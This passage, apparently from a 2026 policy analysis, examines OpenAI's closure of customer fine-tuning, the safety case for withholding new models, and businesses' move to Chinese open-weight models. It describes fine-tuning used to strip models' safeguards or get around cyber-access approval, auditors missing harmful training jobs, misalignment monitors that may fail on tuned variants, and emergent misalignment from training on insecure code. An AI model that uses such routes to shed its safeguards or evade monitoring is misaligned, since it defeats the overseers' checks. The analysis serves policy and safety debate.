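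Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has sections on recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, but none on customers' fine-tuning. A risk report could still cover fine-tuning as one of the ways people might misuse a model. Google has not publicly connected its Frontier Safety Framework to its choice of which Gemini models customers can tune.

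### The case for withholding new models

Withholding a model from fine-tuning works even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas the other checks have to recognise something harmful in a training file, a tuned model or a request. The best published auditor missed about four in ten harmful training jobs. A provider may accept that failure rate for an old, weak base model, but it looks much worse for a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own.

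Withholding its newest models from fine-tuning also helps OpenAI keep different levels of access for different customers. Since August 2026 it has had two tiers for defensive cybersecurity work. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, includes GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks such as code review. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval and includes models trained for work such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. As with Gemini 3.8 Flash, fine-tuning GPT-5.6 Sol could let some customers get around part of that approval process.

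With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that looks for signs of misalignment while the model works as an agent and can stop a conversation for review. OpenAI designed the monitoring for a model it had trained and tested itself. Customers' fine-tuned versions might each misbehave slightly differently, and OpenAI would have to check whether the monitoring still worked on them.

The protection lasts only until similar abilities are available elsewhere. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cited this finding in their report on Chinese models. By that measure, keeping a flagship model closed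 to tuning might give about five months of protection in cybersecurity.

Five months can be valuable, since defenders can use the time to fix software. Safety is therefore a good reason to withhold the newest models until open-weight models catch up, but a poor reason to close the whole service. OpenAI has not followed this approach. It has never offered fine-tuning for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and is ending it for GPT-4.1, released that April.

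### What customers and researchers lose

Customers lose the money and work they put into their tuned models. A different base model will respond differently to the same training file, so a company that tuned GPT-4.1 mini to sort insurance claims would have to train a replacement and compare its errors with the old model's, or write and test a long prompt instead.

Outside researchers lose a way to study the most capable closed models. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment partly by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's self-serve service, and might have missed it if they had been limited to GPT-4o mini. Nobody outside OpenAI can now use that service to test whether the same training misaligns GPT-6. OpenAI's own researchers can still run the experiment, but independent teams cannot check their results on the same model.

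The closing rules were particularly hard on research groups, because academics often train a model for one paper and then stop using it. Such a group would have lost access on 2 July unless it had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. A developer in the forum discussion regretted that "no aspect of machine learning experimentation" would remain in OpenAI's products.

Open-weight models are a partial substitute for OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Researchers can inspect the models' internal activity, which the service never allowed, and a provider's unannounced changes cannot affect the results. But experiments on open-weight models cannot show whether a closed model's safety training would survive the same fine-tuning, or whether its provider would notice the attack.

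### Customers who turn to open-weight models

Businesses that want more control over a model can also use open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, could be customised and performed nearly as well as the best American models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the three companies the committees examined used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

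At least one of them, Airbnb, explicitly cited customisation as a reason. It told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility", according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI's fine-tuning service could not have given Anysphere the same freedom, even before the closure, because OpenAI kept the weights and chose the training methods.

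In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American customers sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure could understate the overall use of open-weight models because it leaves out companies that run them on their own computers, but it could also overstate it because companies that buy only from OpenAI have little need for OpenRouter.

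This evidence doesn't show that OpenAI's closure drove customers to Chinese models. The committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb in April 2026, a month before the closing notice, because the two companies were already using such models. Price could explain much of the shift, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Companies like Anysphere, which have their own training teams, would probably have needed more than a self-serve product anyway. Smaller customers are the most likely to switch because of the closure, but nobody has published figures on how many did.

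The trend may also reverse for some companies. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops its own Grok models, so Cursor has an alternative that most companies lack.

The effect on safety depends largely on where former OpenAI customers go, because those who move to Azure are still subject to Microsoft's checks, while those who download an open-weight model avoid such checks entirely. The committees wrote that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That is far more than it cost to override many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, but a criminal group could still afford it.

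Responsible companies can add their own protections. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and uses several overlapping guardrails. These measures protect DoorDash and its customers from a faulty model, but they do not stop someone else from downloading the same model to commit fraud.

The committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and starting a national programme to build American open-weight ones. The House Select Committee on China had argued, when announcing its letter to DoorDash, that companies should not have to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and Chinese ones. An American open-weight model could reduce dependence on China and restore much of the customisation that OpenAI is withdrawing, but anyone who downloaded it could also train away its refusals.
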